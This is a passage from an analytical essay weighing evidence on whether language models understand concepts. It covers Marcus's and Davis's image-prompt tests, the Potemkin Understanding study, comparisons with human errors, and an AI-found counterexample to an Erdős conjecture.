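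But training on the five prompts can't be the whole explanation. Marcus himself reports that GPT-4o got a different prompt right, for a scientist at a nightclub holding a frisbee with a basketball on it. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025) provides better evidence because it repeats all 17 of Davis's earlier tests, including those ChatGPT had passed. In November 2024, ChatGPT failed 11 of them, even with two chances to correct each picture. In July 2025, it failed only four of those 11, plus a new test that asked for a bicycle with both pedals visible. Davis's prompts were public too, but OpenAI seems unlikely to have trained a model specifically to draw rabbits with four ears.

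So the improvement extended well beyond known examples, but anybody could still find failures. The improvement counts against the strict form of the third premise, that a correction fixes only the example. It does not refute Marcus's claim that something is still missing. But how quickly an expert finds six failures is a poor measure of how much is missing, because the expert chooses prompts that are likely to fail.

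### Right definitions, wrong uses

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes the critics' argument more systematically. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which had impressive fronts and nothing behind them. In the paper's first example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then fills a gap in such a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme and, when asked, says the word doesn't rhyme.

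Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test people's understanding with only a few of the possible questions about a subject because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes the mistake. In their notation, an interpretation *f* of a concept labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct one. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if every human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on *S* agrees with it everywhere.

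This may not work for a model. If a model can misunderstand haiku in a way that no person would, it may answer every question in *S* correctly and still be wrong about other haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore hold that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand things as people do. That condition is stricter than necessary, because an exam would still work if models had misunderstandings that people don't have, as long as each one led to a wrong answer on at least one exam question.

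The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they made mistakes with a concept after defining it correctly.

| Task | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | about 28% |
| Write an example that meets given conditions | 40% |
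| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% |

The paper gives the first figure as 0.55, because it doubles the error rate so that pure guessing scores 1.

The obvious objection is that people can also define concepts they can't use. Many students can define a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one, and knowing the metre isn't enough to write a good line of verse. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they give no human scores for comparison. This is a serious gap because their argument depends on a difference between models and people.

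The researchers also addressed the related worry that a definition alone is too weak a test. When they required models to classify several examples correctly as well, the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. But the researchers counted a concept as understood only if the model answered all ten further questions correctly, and a model that was right 95% of the time would do that only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

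Mancoridis and colleagues also asked each model to write examples and non-examples of a concept, and later to say which was which. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, which supports their view that its grasp of the concepts is incoherent. DeepSeek R1 did so only about 2% of the time, and o3-mini, another reasoning model, less than 2%. Yet DeepSeek R1 got 52% of the editing questions wrong, so those mistakes must have a cause other than inconsistency. The study tested no models released after early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it on current models.

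### How people get easy questions wrong

People also make mistakes about things they understand. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. The lines still look unequal after you measure them. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, although they know it was Noah. People also sometimes put milk away in the cupboard, although they know it belongs in the fridge.

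A mistake is weaker evidence that a model doesn't understand a subject if people who do understand it often make the same mistake. More than a quarter of people (28.5%) chose to walk to the car wash, and most of them presumably know what a car wash is for. A system that guessed would choose walking half the time, so it would be only about 1.75 times as likely as a person to give that wrong answer. Hardly anyone who had just spelled "seventeen" aloud would keep insisting that it has three e's, so that mistake is much better evidence that something is wrong, at least with that model.

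In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) point to another difference between people and models, which is that people can usually correct themselves on reflection. They asked seven models and 400 people questions such as whether Mary deceived Lucy, given that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary". As a group, the models did no better than chance and often changed their answers when asked again, while the people were mostly right and consistent. ChatGPT-4, the best model, scored 83%, and 51 of the people made no mistakes.

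Those models are now old, and later ones can often correct themselves too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always corrected itself when Jo asked how the car would get washed. Dentella and colleagues also fault earlier models for accepting a question about where to bury the survivors of a plane crash, but that well-known trick question catches people as well.

The statistician Andrew Gelman compares chatbots to well-read people on autopilot. In *Retroactively Validated Hype* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2026), he discusses some of Smith's examples. In one, a language model treated noughts and crosses on a board turned by 90 degrees as a new game, and recommended turning the board left to challenge experts. In another, someone swapped both the positions and the moves of the knights and bishops in chess. OpenAI's model o1 praised the new tactics, although only the pieces'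 names had changed. Gelman says he might respond much the same way if he weren't paying attention. He thinks that intelligence is partly something you do, and that a person who is bluffing isn't doing it at that moment.

Readers of Gelman's blog found that newer models did better, especially when they reasoned before answering. Gemini 3's fast version got the chess question wrong. Its reasoning version then noticed the mistake, but the answer was online by then. If Gelman is right, some mistakes happen because a model does not apply what it has learned, so they do not show that it learned nothing.

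Still, models and people fail on different inputs. In the riddle study, people did much better on the altered riddles than on the genuine ones, while the models did the reverse. A person who can solve a hard riddle will usually see that the easy version has no trick, so we can reasonably infer the second ability from the first. Mancoridis and colleagues are right that the same inference is unsafe for models, even if their own test doesn't prove it.

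### Problems with no known answer

The best evidence that models do more than collect answers comes from problems that nobody had solved before. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. For nearly 80 years, mathematicians had believed that the arrangements with the most such pairs looked roughly like square grids. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (Marcus, 2026) called the result "clearly impressive". A few weeks later, Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) mentioned dozens of more obscure theorems.

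No developer could have patched in these answers. Even if the models combined known methods, doing so to solve a new problem is generalisation, and mathematicians do it too. But we can't learn much about reliability from the solved problems, because we hear about the successes and not about all the failed attempts.

Marcus's better reply is that his claim was about language models trained only on ever more text. He said in 2022 that combining them with other methods might help, and today's models are also trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning and can often run programs. So the results don't refute his claim about training on text alone, but they show that current systems can go far beyond their training examples, at least in mathematics.

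### Why brilliant results and silly errors coexist

Anyone who can do research in mathematics can count the letters in a word, because children learn to count first. Models do not learn in that order. A well-defined mathematical problem states everything the model needs, and developers can often check the answer automatically, so such problems are good material for reinforcement learning. By contrast, a model does not see how a token is spelled, and the car wash question does not mention that the car must be there. A task that seems easy to a person may therefore be hard for a model for reasons unrelated to how advanced the subject is.

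Models also put much more work into a research problem than into counting letters. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in a thousand tries. With 3,000 tries, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a program or a mathematician can discard the wrong ones. Someone who asks ChatGPT's voice mode to count letters gets one quick, unchecked try from a weaker model.

Finally, many people are looking for mistakes. If a chatbot received a billion messages a day and gave an absurd answer to one in a million, it would still give a thousand absurd answers a day, and a good screenshot of one is enough for a news story.

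Keller and Eisenmann argue that critics often treat understanding as all or nothing. If it were, a single failure that no person would make could prove that a model had none. But people have most mental abilities to different degrees, and a failure may have another cause. Models that misjudged what someone believed about a transparent bag of popcorn often got it right once researchers stated that she could see the popcorn. These models could keep track of beliefs but had not inferred that she could see through the bag.

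If understanding means behaving reliably on new cases, successes and failures both count directly as evidence, but each subject has to be judged separately. The Erdős result is a success in geometry, though a single success does not show reliability. GPT-4o was unreliable on pictures with many unusual details. An overall verdict would require weighting the subjects, and mathematicians would choose different weights from people who want directions.

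Evidence about internal procedures is less direct. OpenAI's model can't have looked up a counterexample that nobody had found, so it must contain procedures that work for at least some problems it has never seen. These need not be the procedures a mathematician would use, just as the models that predicted orbits used ellipses instead of forces. A silly error shows that no suitable procedure controlled that answer, either because the model doesn't have one or because the question didn't trigger it. A hint that doesn't give away the answer can help distinguish these cases, because it should improve the answer only if the model has the procedure.

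Neither the mathematical results nor the mistakes are much evidence about understanding in the stronger sense of grasping meaning. Someone who agrees with Searle can accept that a model disproved Erdős's conjecture and still deny that the model knows what a point is. Miscounting letters doesn't support that denial, because a tired person can miscount the letters in "strawberry" and still have experiences and know what strawberries are.
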